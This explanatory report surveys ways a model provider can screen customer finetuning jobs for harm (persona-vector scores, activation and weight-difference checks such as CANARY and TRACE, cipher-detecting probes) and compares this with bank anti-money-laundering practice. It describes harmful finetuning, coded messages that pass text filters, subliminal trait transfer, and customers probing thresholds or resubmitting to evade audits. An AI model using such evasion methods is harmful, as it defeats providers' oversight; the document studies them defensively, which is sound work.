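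Some traits correspond to a direction in the model's activation space. To find the direction for dishonesty, researchers can have a model answer the same questions under instructions to be honest and under instructions to lie. They then average the activations in each group and subtract the honest average from the dishonest one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the result a persona vector and explains that software can derive it from only a description of the trait. If the dishonest answers average (5, 7) and the honest ones (2, 3), the difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to a length of 1. The dot product of any other activations with this scaled vector measures how far they lie in the dishonest direction.

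Adding one of these vectors to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the vectors form early in pre-training and still work after post-training, so a provider could probably compute them once for each base model and use them for every customer. But a vector also includes any other difference between the two groups of answers, such as tone.

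### Scoring a file before training

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed screening training data with persona vectors. The software runs the original model on each prompt twice, once with the customer's reply and once with the reply that the model would have given. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the score as

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector, x the prompt, y the customer's reply, y′ the model's own reply, and a the activations at a chosen layer.

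Suppose the dishonesty vector v is (0.6, 0.8). In one training example, the customer's reply about car repairs has activations (6, 3), which have a projection of 6.0 onto v. The model's own reply has activations (4, 2) and a projection of 4.0, so the example scores the difference, 2.0. Another example asks for a villain's speech in a play. The customer's speech has activations (7, 6) and the model's has (9, 4.5). Both projections are 9.0, so the example scores zero. The customer's speech lies further in the dishonest direction than the car advice, but the model would have written something similar, so it has less to learn from the speech.

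Averaging the scores over a whole file can reveal a shift too small to detect in any one example.

Kowal and colleagues tested how well such scores pick out the examples responsible for a trait. Each of their four files contained half harmless examples and half flawed medical advice, opinions, code or math solutions. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and had a language model rate how "evil" or flattering the results were. The scores worked well for medical advice and opinions, where the training data resembled the test questions. They were less reliable for wrong math than slower methods based on gradients. This is a concern because an innocuous file's subject may have no obvious connection with the harm it causes.

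The check took 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for a gradient method. Leaving out the model's own replies cut the time to 57 seconds, but this shortcut sometimes failed completely on the math file.

The shortcut did better on OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training a small Qwen model on all of the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the shortcut rated safest gave a score of 0.8 and the same conversational ability. These differences are small, and they come from using the shortcut to choose which training examples to keep. To accept or reject whole jobs, a provider would also need to know how many harmless files score high, which the study didn't measure.

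### Files that text filters had passed

A harder test uses files without any harmful content. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about math, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels by how wrong they were. In math, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The training data's scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose with wrongness, so a provider using them to compare these files before training would have ranked the risks roughly correctly.

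The next test used 12 facts from recent news, with one true file and two false files for each. Both false files asserted the same untrue outcome. One came from a model that had only been told to assert it, and the other from a model that had been given a coherent story in which it was true. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false file, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. Both tools were working properly, since they flagged between 76% and 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

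The false files scored higher than the true ones on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. For 11 of the 12 facts, the false file without the story caused more misalignment than the one with it, yet the two kinds of file had similar scores on all eight traits. The vectors detected that the data was false, which is useful to know, but they didn't identify which false files were more harmful.

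Another measurement, taken after training, predicted the harm much better. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a truthfulness probe, a direction in the model's activations that separates statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. Models became more misaligned when they stated the false outcome but still represented the real one as true. Across the facts taught without a story, the correlation between how strongly a model still represented the real outcome as true and how misaligned it became was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. A provider could use the probe to check a job that updates a model's knowledge if somebody knows which facts the job is meant to change, but it is less useful for a file whose purpose is unclear.

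The only harmless files in these tests were true versions of the false ones. Real customers may have good reasons to contradict what a model has learned. A newspaper may want to teach it who won last month's election, and a game studio may want a character who believes dragons exist. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model that learned the old fact can fail to distinguish a real update from a falsehood, though they didn't test events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Until someone scores a large and varied set of such files, a high dishonesty score justifies asking the customer about the job but not rejecting it.

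The method also covers only traits that someone has thought to include. A love of owls or a faint political lean would go unnoticed without a vector for it. Chen and colleagues' forecasting agent has a similar limitation because it forecasts 16 named faults. For future work, they suggest forecasting whether a file will cause any misalignment at all, and testing this on faults that weren't used to fit the forecaster.

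Even a perfect analysis of the training data would not be enough to predict what the model will learn, because the training method also matters. Nadaf describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. The model moved towards a misaligned persona when they used LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights on the same data. A score based only on the training file and the original model would be the same in both cases.

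### Comparing the model before and after training

Once training has finished, the provider can measure how the activations changed. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, runs 10 to 30 prompts through the original and the finetuned model and subtracts their activations at the last token of each prompt:

Δh(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_base(x)

Much of this difference comes from style, since finetuning often changes formatting and tone. CANARY therefore passes it through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Many such features have a recognizable meaning. The software drops the features that appear to reflect style, rebuilds the difference from the others, and takes its squared length as the score:

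S(x) = |filtered Δh(x)|²

For example, a filtered difference of (1, 2, 2) scores 9. The check then compares the average score over all the prompts with a clean reference, the score of a model finetuned on harmless data. It raises an alarm when the average reaches two standard deviations above the reference.

The method works without generating text or labeling prompts as harmful or harmless. It does need an original model that the provider trusts, which is easy for the provider's own models. A clean reference is harder to choose. Finetuning may change a bank's customer-service bot and a protein model in very different ways, so a provider can't be sure which harmless job to compare a new one with.

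Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into harmless medical examples at seven levels from 1% to 20%. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the activation check had an AUC of 1.000 at every level, while a method that looks for harm in generated text found nothing below 7.5%. The paper's summary reports the 1% result for four models, but the detailed results at 1% cover only the smallest. At 5%, three of the four models reached an AUC of at least 0.95 and the fourth reached about 0.82. With LoRA, the AUC on the smallest model dropped to between 0.82 and 0.86, which is a serious weakness for commercial services because many of them use LoRA to save money.

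There are two reasons to be cautious about the perfect scores. First, the AUC appears to compare contaminated and clean models' scores on individual prompts. A check can separate two particular models perfectly on every prompt and still be poor at separating harmful jobs from harmless ones in general. Second, the gap between clean and contaminated models grew only from 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful data to 3.67 with 20%. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that the score rises in proportion to the amount of harmful data. Because twenty times as much harmful advice barely changed the gap, the score may partly reflect some other difference between the training runs.

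The false positive rate is "below 2.5% by construction", according to the paper. This figure assumes a normal distribution, in which about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the average. It holds for new jobs only if their scores are distributed like the reference scores. If another kind of harmless job scored one standard deviation higher on average, about 16% of such jobs would set off the alarm. If it scored two standard deviations higher, half would.

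Parekh also tested two other kinds of harmless training, a legal persona and random tokens, and neither was distinguishable from the reference. So the score doesn't rise after just any unusual training. But no customer wants a model trained on random tokens, so the legal persona was the only realistic alternative to harmless medical advice, and all the harmful data was medical advice too.

### An outside test of CANARY

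Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tested CANARY on four larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, finetuned with LoRA. Its average AUC was between 0.66 and 0.73, depending on the test. They may have understated its performance, because they adapted it to their setup and were comparing it with their own method. But Parekh's weaker LoRA results also suggest that CANARY performs worse on models finetuned with LoRA.

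One test of CANARY is especially good at showing whether a check detects harm or just unusual data. It uses pairs of models trained on identical harmful requests, in the same order and with the same settings, except that one model learned to comply and the other learned to refuse. A check that merely reacts to alarming subjects would treat both models alike. CANARY's AUC on this test was 0.66, its lowest.

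Their own method, TRACE, had an AUC of 0.99 on this test. It examines the change in the weights instead of the activations, and compares it with two references. One is the average change from training models to comply with harmful requests, and the other is the average from training on refusals and ordinary tasks such as chat, math and programming. The software finds the combination of the two that best fits the customer's model and reports the harmful part as a share:

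s = γ_harm / (γ_harm + γ_harmless)

If the best fit uses 0.2 of the harmful reference and 0.6 of the harmless one, the score is 0.25. The method doesn't need the customer's data or any prompts.

TRACE also did well on datasets not used for its references, but those datasets taught the same kind of harm, compliance with openly harmful requests. A model that refuses such requests but has taken on a dictator's identity might resemble neither reference. The formula would still give it a score between 0 and 1, because it only compares the two parts and doesn't measure how badly both fit.

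### Reading what a model was trained on

CANARY reduces the change in activations to one number. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried to interpret the change. They ran the original and finetuned models on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the training data, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

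They read these averages in two ways. The first converts a difference into the words most closely related to it. The second adds an enlarged copy of the difference to the finetuned model's activations while the model writes. When they used the second method on a model that had learned to express a love of cats and prompted it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

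An AI agent then used the results to guess what each of 33 models had been trained for. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and their training data included false facts, bad advice and a word-guessing game. The agent identified the general purpose of 91% of the models when it had the activation results and asked the models five questions, compared with 39% when it asked 50 questions without the activation results.

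For most of these models, a provider could learn as much by reading the training file. The exception is the cat-loving model, which learned its preference from number sequences through subliminal learning, so its file gives no clue about what to test. The agent identified the preference from the activation differences without asking the model any questions. In such cases, activation differences could be very useful for deciding what to target in elicitation. This is only one model, though, and the researchers chose it because its preference was reliable.

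The traces are a sign of narrow training, whether or not it is harmful. A model trained on facts about cake baking has them too. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes them. If all the examples share a feature, the model can reduce its loss by representing that feature all the time, even when it is irrelevant. As evidence, they found that removing the activation difference made models worse at predicting their own training data, but made two of the three models they tested better at predicting unrelated text.

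This also explains why the method fails on broader data. Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts training data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose, and ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Many honest customers upload mixed files, so a provider can't treat the absence of a trace as evidence that a model is safe. The facts that gave a model Hitler's identity were probably too small a share of their file to leave a readable trace.

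These failures are hard to reconcile with CANARY's perfect detection at 1%. The tests did differ, since Parekh used prompts from the training subject and checked only whether the model had changed, while Minder and colleagues used random text and tried to identify what it had learned. Even so, the contrast is another reason to repeat CANARY's test on larger models.

Comparing outputs may work better than comparing activations. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran the original and finetuned models on ordinary text and compared their scores for every possible next token. They listed the tokens whose scores finetuning had raised most at each position, then counted how often each token appeared on these lists. This produced more relevant words than the activation method at every ratio of unrelated text to training data they tried, up to two to one. In another model, a single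 pass found words related to more than a third of the biases researchers had planted.

Tools that read activations also helped little in the AuditBench tests of models with hidden habits. Sheshadri and colleagues found that these tools raised an agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. Even at their best, they did worse than the best text-only tools.

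### Probes that watch a model in use

A provider can also read activations while customers use the released model. This could catch hidden harmful requests that a text filter misses. If the model can answer such a request, the harmful meaning should be present in its activations even when the words look innocent.

Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested this on models that had learned to exchange harmful messages in code. Their probe is a simple formula that turns the activations at the last token, h, into a probability of harm. In its usual form it is

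p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The software fits the weights w and the constant b to labeled examples. If w·h + b is 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is −3, the probability is 5%.

Youstra and colleagues finetuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B on ordinary and harmful datasets, and trained a single probe on activations from many of the copies. A probe trained on just one copy might have depended on that copy's peculiarities. They told the two language-model monitors to watch for coded messages and gave them examples. The table gives each monitor's lowest accuracy on three groups of tests.

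| Monitor | Ordinary jobs | Codes used to train the probe | New codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99.6% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Separate Claude model | 83.0% | 45.8% | 80.7% |
| The finetuned model itself | 86.0% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 65.9% | 0% | 0% |

The probe did best in every group, and one of the new codes was of a type it had not been trained on. The ordinary jobs were also more varied than in the other activation studies. They included training models for general conversation, protein research and imitating a stronger model's answers, and training separate models for 57 academic subjects.

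However, the tests can't show whether the probe detects harm or only whether a message is in code. Every test message on the models that had learned a code was harmful, while the harmless messages all came from ordinary jobs and weren't in code. A probe that flagged anything in code, and also recognized plainly worded harmful requests, would have scored the same. A probe trained only on plain text was poor at detecting coded harm but improved dramatically when one family of codes was added to its training, which fits this explanation well.

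Some evidence suggests that the probe's direction is related to harm. When Youstra and colleagues added it to a model's activations, the model answered a harmful request that it would normally refuse, but its answer to a harmless question didn't change in any important way. They also removed the direction from the data, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this hundreds of times. The first 100 directions all worked almost perfectly. They concluded that harm is spread over many directions, so a monitor that reads only one could miss some of it. But an easy test could produce the same pattern, because coded and plain text probably differ in many ways.

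Testing the probe on harmless messages in the same codes would show whether it detects harm or just unusual training. This matters in practice because an honest customer might train a model on a private notation for chess openings or spare parts, and a probe that detects unusual training could flag every request that customer makes.

Youstra and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the probe. The probe is also unlikely to detect a model that gives reckless advice in reply to an innocent question about savings, because the probe was trained on harmful requests and the user's question is harmless.

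False alarms add up faster here than in checks on whole jobs, because the probe classifies every message. An accuracy of 99.6% could mean a false positive rate of up to 0.8% if half the test messages were harmless. At that rate, a chatbot that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would set off about 80 false alarms daily. A provider would have to compare each finetuned model's alert rate with that of similar models before it could tell whether a customer was doing anything wrong.

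## What finetuning screening can and cannot take from anti-money-laundering practice

A provider with all the checks described so far would still have to decide which jobs to examine closely, how much to trust a flag, and what to do about the customer. Banks have made similar decisions about split payments for decades.

| | Bank looking for split payments | Provider screening a finetuning job |
|---|---|---|
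| Unit examined | One deposit or transfer | One training example |
| What links the units | Names, account numbers and dates in the bank's records | A shared file, plus similarities that software has to infer |
| Role of purpose | Defines the offense of structuring | Affects how to treat the customer, not whether the model is harmful |
| Evidence of harm | Facts outside the payments, such as where the money came from | The finished model's behavior |
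| Who reviews | Bank staff, then law enforcement | Mostly the provider's own software |
| Who learns the outcome | The customer hears nothing and the bank seldom hears back | The customer hears at once, but nobody may notice a harmful model that passed |

A tutoring company could finetune a model on innocent math problems and unintentionally make it harmful. Structuring, which means splitting up transactions to evade a reporting requirement, has no equivalent case, because a customer who didn't intend to evade a report hasn't committed the offense.

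### Recorded links and inferred links

When a man with $36,000 pays four money mules, his bank records who received the money, how much and when. The bank keeps these records for its own accounts, so they exist before anyone suspects him. A training file shows only that the examples were submitted together and in what order. If the examples are harmful because they all describe one person, or all imply the same kind of author, the provider has to infer that connection from their content.

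The search is much larger for a finetuning file than for a bank. A bank with 3,000 accounts, each of which has transacted with ten others, has 15,000 links to examine. A file of 3,000 examples contains about 4.5 million pairs, and any pair might share a subject, a tone or a feature that affects only the model. The harmful pattern may also involve 90 examples rather than two.

The more patterns a provider looks for, the more it will find by accident. If software tests a harmless file for m independent patterns, and each test has a false positive rate of f, the chance of at least one false alarm is

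1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If a provider tests each file for 100 patterns, and each test independently has a 1% chance of flagging a harmless file, a harmless file has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. To keep that chance at 1%, the provider would have to lower each test's false-positive rate to about 0.01%, and would then miss more harmful files.

Inferred links are also harder to discuss with a customer. A bank can ask about eight particular deposits, but few finetuning customers could respond usefully if told that their examples have similar gradients. The link may also depend on the base model as well as the file, since number lists generated by a teacher model that prefers owls rarely pass on that preference to a student with a different base model.

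Providers do have a few recorded links. OpenAI's guide suggests collecting a larger model's replies and finetuning a smaller model on them, and notes that one OpenAI interface stores replies for 30 days by default. If a customer uploads such replies within that time, OpenAI could in principle match them to the model and instructions that produced them. A match would be much better evidence of where the data came from than the customer's word.

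The provider also holds the complete set of examples, because they can only have their combined effect if somebody trains one model on all of them. A launderer, by contrast, can break the trail by withdrawing cash or moving to another bank.

### Testing the model instead of reconstructing a crime

Before releasing a finetuned model, a provider can put the same thousand questions to it and to the original model and compare the answers. A bank investigator works from past payments and can't run a similar test to find out whether a customer who split $74,000 into smaller deposits would have deposited it all at once if there had been no reporting rule.

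A provider can also test whether particular examples caused a problem. Suppose a reviewer suspects 90 examples out of 3,000. The provider trains one copy of the model without those 90 and another without 90 chosen at random. If the bad behavior disappears only when the suspected examples are missing, they were probably responsible. At $120 a job, the average price that Egler and colleagues paid, the two extra copies would cost $240. That is too much to spend on every upload but reasonable for a few disputed ones.

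Testing the finetuned model also has limits. If 300 randomly chosen prompts produce no bad answers, the provider can be 95% confident that the rate of bad answers is below 1% for prompts of that kind. The result doesn't cover other kinds of prompts, such as those that brought out the Hitler identity, so the provider still needs the training file as a source of test questions.

### Is a bank the right comparison?

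The best argument for learning from banks is that they have already made many of the mistakes a finetuning provider is likely to make. Banks and providers both look for a few harmful cases among a great many legitimate ones, and can't find them by inspecting one transaction or training example at a time. Both also have customers who may change their behavior once they know the rules. Banks have learned two lessons that apply outside finance. An alarming pattern can have an ordinary explanation, such as the café owner's insurance, and staff who fear blame will escalate too many cases.

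However, one could argue that a finetuning provider is more like a car manufacturer than a bank, because it can test the finetuned model directly, as a manufacturer crash-tests a car. Banks study customers' records because they have no equivalent test. Anti-money-laundering practice also starts from suspicion of the customer, which is a poor approach if most damaged models come from honest people. Its record is also a weak reason to copy it, since few suspicious activity reports (SARs) start a criminal case and nobody knows how much laundering the system prevents.

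This objection seems right about the decision to release a model, which should depend mainly on tests of that model. But such a test, like a crash test, doesn't help with a customer who returns under another name after a ban, or who submits a slightly different file after every rejection. Banks have more relevant experience with this than carmakers do, because bank customers react to screening and car parts don't react to tests.

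### What a flag is worth

Suppose a provider runs the auditing agent on 100,000 finetuning jobs, of which 100 are harmful. At the 56.2% detection rate and 1% false positive rate from Egler and colleagues' study, the agent would flag about 56 of the harmful jobs and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 5% of the flagged jobs would be harmful. If only ten of the 100,000 jobs were harmful, that share would be about 0.6%.

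A first screen that takes little compute could help. Suppose it selects 80% of the harmful jobs and 5% of the harmless ones for an audit, and the provider releases the rest unaudited. In the table, the number of harmful jobs and the first screen's figures are invented, and the calculations treat the screen's errors as independent of the agent's.

| | 100 harmful jobs in 100,000 | 10 harmful jobs in 100,000 |
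|---|---|---|
| Agent alone: harmful jobs flagged | 56 | 6 |
| Agent alone: harmless jobs flagged | 999 | 1,000 |
| Agent alone: precision | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| Screen, then agent: harmful jobs flagged | 45 | 4 or 5 |
| Screen, then agent: harmless jobs flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Screen, then agent: precision | 47% | 8% |

If 100 of 100,000 jobs are harmful, the first screen misses 11 that the agent would have caught, but it removes 95% of the false alarms and reduces the number of audits from 100,000 to 5,075. The screen multiplies the odds of harm by 0.8/0.05, or 16, and the agent multiplies them by 56.2. Together they multiply the odds by about 900, which brings odds of 1 to 999 close to even.

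Banks can work with low precision because people review the alerts. Among the American banks in the 2018 survey, about one alert in 25 led to a SAR. Based on those banks' spending, $150 is a generous estimate for each review. At that rate, a provider that used the agent alone would pay about $158,000 to review its 1,055 flagged jobs, or $2,800 for each harmful job found. With the first screen, it would pay about $320 for each. A provider that automatically blocked every flagged job would save this money but would also block customers' harmless jobs.

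These results depend heavily on the independence assumption, which is probably wrong. A file in Kashmiri looks strange to almost any automated reader, so the screen is probably more likely to select it and the agent more likely to flag it. If the agent wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless jobs that reached it, instead of 1%, it would raise 250 false alarms and precision would drop to 15%. In the worst case, the screen would select every harmless job that the agent would flag. All 999 false alarms would remain, and the provider would save only the cost of auditing the jobs that the screen left out.

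The provider would benefit if the screen tended to select the harmful jobs that the agent can catch. If it selected every one of them, the provider would still find all 56, but if it tended to select the ones that the agent misses, the provider might find only 36.

The two stages should use different evidence so that they make fewer of the same mistakes. Two language models that read the same file will probably be misled by the same oddities, while a check on the change in the model's weights may not be. The provider can estimate how much the mistakes overlap by auditing some of the jobs that the screen didn't select.

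The agent's false positive rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03% to 5.4%. With 100 harmful jobs and no first screen, precision would be 65% at the low end of that interval and 1% at the high end.

### Who pays for false alarms

A mistaken alert usually doesn't harm a bank's customer, but when a provider blocks a harmless finetuning job, the customer gets the model late or not at all. A provider should therefore be less willing than a bank to act on a weak signal, unless it can review the job quickly.

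The cost also falls unevenly. Suppose 2,000 of the 99,900 harmless jobs involve unusual material, such as protein sequences or rare languages, and the agent flags 30% of these. That accounts for 600 of the 999 false alarms. The other 399 are spread over 97,900 ordinary jobs, a rate of 0.4%. A laboratory that submits ten protein jobs a year would then have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 4% for an online shop. (This again treats the jobs as independent. The laboratory's files probably resemble one another, so the agent might flag all ten or none.)

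These figures are invented, but Egler and colleagues' protein job did receive high scores. A biology company whose job scored high would want to know whether the provider had found a fault in the company's model or didn't understand the data.

A provider should calculate false positive rates separately for different languages and fields, because the average can be acceptable even if the service is useless to biologists. It could also let customers with unusual data arrange a review before they upload. This would probably not need many reviewers. davevoutila put the number of Microsoft's customers for finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in the hundreds, whereas even a medium-sized bank has hundreds of thousands of clients. Those customers can submit many jobs, but a customer's explanation for one job will often cover the next.

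### Adding up jobs, accounts and providers

A provider that reviews finetuning jobs one at a time can miss harm spread across several jobs, just as a bank that reviews deposits one at a time can miss money laundering. OpenAI lets customers finetune a model they have already finetuned, so the final model may reflect several training files that each passed separate checks.

Repeated finetuning can make a model harmful even when the customer has no bad intentions. Suppose a shop updates its chatbot every month. The original model answers 5% of harmful requests, and each update raises the rate by two percentage points. A check that allows an increase of three points over the previous version would pass every update, and after a year the chatbot would answer 29% of harmful requests. The same check against the original model would stop the second update. Egler and colleagues assume that the model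 is harmless before finetuning, which is reasonable for the developer's own model but not for a customer's eleventh version of it. The provider should keep the original model for comparison and review the training files from all the updates together.

One job can also produce several models. OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model after each pass through the data and keeps the last three. A provider that offers such copies should test each one, because an earlier copy may behave differently from the final model.

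Linking different customers' accounts is less useful to a finetuning provider than to a bank. Money from four mules can end up in one account, but examples in four separate jobs train four separate models, and the customer can't combine those models if they stay on the provider's servers. Linking accounts is more useful for recognizing somebody who has come back after a rejection or a ban.

The closest parallel to smurfing in AI comes from ordinary use of a model rather than finetuning. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting its Claude models' replies to train their own. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. One example prompt asks for careful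 data analysis and seems harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Repeated prompts alone would be weak evidence, because a popular textbook could lead thousands of students to use similar ones. Anthropic also had records of links between accounts, including shared payment methods, shared internet addresses and synchronized timing. These links are much more like the evidence a bank uses, and a finetuning provider has them too. They can connect two customers who upload different files, but they can't show that either file is harmful. The links can also be innocent, since students at one university may share an internet address and a payment card.

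Customers can also move between providers, so companies might want to compare what they have seen. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. According to the forum's page *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, including data poisoning, as well as threats and dangerous capabilities. Information about threats can include who may be behind them. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the forum reported that members had shared all three kinds of information and that it planned to include some companies outside the forum, starting with other frontier developers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect the kind of copying that Anthropic described. None of these accounts mentions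 sharing rejected finetuning jobs, although the agreement seems broad enough to allow it.

American companies also worry that cooperation with competitors could break antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill meant to remove that worry. A summary from Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), explains that current law protects companies that share information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI threats. The bill would give AI developers a defense in court if they worked together in good faith and only to address a security risk the bill covers. Gold reported in September that senators had tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

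Legal protection helps, but banks' experience suggests that it may not be enough. Section 314(b) has protected information sharing between banks for over two decades, yet banks seldom report using it. Many had held back from sharing because they weren't confident that the law protected them. In June 2026 FinCEN said in new guidance that banks may share information in real time and may share suspicions of fraud (Orrick, *FinCEN issues updated guidance for financial institutions*, 2026). American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* pointed out that this is only FinCEN's reading of the law, which no court has tested as applied to fraud. The defense in the AI bill might cause similar doubts, since a company would still have to convince a court that it qualified.

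Privacy is a more serious objection. Dutch banks set up a joint company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), to look for money laundering in their combined payments. In July 2024 they decided to wind it down because its design conflicted with new European Union rules, as O'Donoghue reported in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024). Nextens, a Dutch publisher, reported that the country's privacy authority had criticized the project as a form of mass surveillance, and that the new rules would allow joint investigations only under strict conditions. The rules still allow some cooperation through partnerships in which banks can share information, according to Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025).

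A finetuning file can be more sensitive than a list of payments. It may contain patients' questions, a company's internal advice or work that gives a business its advantage, and a provider that receives the file may be a competitor. Providers could exchange short fingerprints of rejected files instead of the files themselves, as Alipay and E-Commerce Bank did with lists of payments. This would reveal little about the data, but simple fingerprints would recognize only the same file or a close copy.

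Sharing decisions would also spread mistakes. Suppose five providers each wrongly reject 1% of harmless files, and their mistakes are independent. An honest customer rejected by one provider can almost certainly find another that will accept the file. If all five adopt the first provider's decision, 1% of honest customers are rejected by all of them. Sharing the reason for a rejection and letting each provider run its own tests would be safer. Even then the benefit would probably be small, because each provider already has the whole file. Pooling raised British banks' simulated detection rate by only five percentage points, even though those banks had much more to learn from one another.

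### Why a provider might block too much or too little

Takáts showed that banks will report too many customers if they are penalized only for the crimes they miss. A finetuning provider doesn't send the government a report on each suspicious customer, but its incentives may be just as lopsided, because a harmful model can make the news and a mistaken rejection that delays a student by a week probably won't.

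Takáts's condition for excessive reporting can be adapted to a provider that is deciding whether to accept a job even though its audit found nothing. It will make more money by rejecting the job if

β₀ · q · L > c

where β₀ is the probability that an unflagged job is harmful, q is the chance that the harm becomes public, L is what the scandal would cost the provider, and c is its profit on the job. In the example with 100 harmful jobs and no first screen, the agent misses 44 of them among about 98,900 unflagged jobs, so β₀ is about 0.044%. If q is 10% and c is $100, the two sides are equal when L is about $2.3 million. A provider that feared a larger loss would be better off selling no finetuning at all. That is the equivalent of a bank that reports everybody, and it is equally unhelpful to the public.

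The opposite mistake is at least as likely, because other people bear most of the harm from a bad model and may never learn that someone finetuned it. If q were 0.1%, L would have to reach about $226 million before the provider had a reason to turn away unflagged jobs. At that point it might also see little reason to pay for audits.

Large penalties for missed jobs would fix the second problem but could cause the first. Takáts's solution for banks combines modest fines with a fee for each report. A provider could similarly give customers a credit whenever it delays a harmless job. The credit would compensate the customer and give the provider a financial reason to reduce false alarms.

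A regulator could also penalize careless screening instead of bad outcomes. This is impossible in Takáts's model because nobody can reconstruct afterward what the bank knew when it judged a transaction. But a finetuning provider can keep the file, both models and the audit report. An outside reviewer could then rerun the audit and judge whether a competent provider would have noticed the problem. A provider that had done a proper audit would face less risk of being penalized for missing a harmful job, so it would have less reason to reject harmless ones.

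Evidence from banks gives this idea some support. In the Italian study by Gara and colleagues, the follow-up action that led banks to report more could be as mild as a letter of reprimand. They also cite a comparison of the Netherlands and the United States after both gave banks more discretion over what to report. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on education, but only more numerous in the United States, where penalties were harsher. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

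### Customers who adapt

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues found in *A Few Steps Further* (2026) that defenses against harmful finetuning of open-weight models often fail against a persistent opponent. A provider that screens jobs on its own servers is in a better position because it can keep changing its checks and turn customers away. But it should expect some customers to learn from their rejections.

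Providers that publish their categories but not their thresholds are acting much like the American authorities who left "suspicion" vague. Secrecy is less effective for a provider, because its customers always find out about a rejection. A provider could at least check whether an unusual number of files score just below its threshold, much as launderers would keep payments just below a bank's limit if they knew it. Such a cluster would suggest that the threshold has become known, and would be a reason to change it.

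Repeated attempts are a bigger problem than leaks. If each audit had an independent 56.2% chance of catching a harmful job, a customer who tried five times would get at least one job through 94% of the time. Attempts with similar files aren't independent, so the real figure should be lower, but an audit is much less useful if it starts from scratch each time. The provider should apply its earlier findings to any similar file from the same customer. Honest developers also resubmit files, so talking to a person after the third rejection would help them and might well discourage a dishonest customer.

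Random audits are harder to plan around. Suppose the provider selects 2% of all jobs at random, regardless of the first screen's result, and gives each one a combined audit by eleven agents. For 100,000 jobs, this would cost about $22,000 at the price of the simplest audits. A customer who submitted one harmful job would have a 2% chance of being audited, and one who submitted 20 would have a 33% chance of having at least one audited.

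The lottery would also help the provider estimate how many harmful jobs it receives, which it can't learn from the jobs it has already flagged. If 0.1% of jobs were harmful, the 2,000 random audits would include two harmful ones on average. Finding none would suggest, with 95% confidence, a base rate below 0.15%. The provider would have to raise that limit to account for harmful jobs that a combined audit misses.

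None of this deters somebody who can quickly open a new account. Anthropic found that networks reselling access to Claude replaced banned accounts with new ones, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, the routes that fraudulent accounts had used most.

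Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and a finetuning provider could do the same for people who want to train its most capable models. The burden would fall partly on the people Anthropic singled out, many of whom are honest and have little money or no established company behind them. Identity checks also would not prevent accidental damage. A provider could reasonably skip them for small jobs on weaker models, since those customers could usually train a comparable open-weight model at home.

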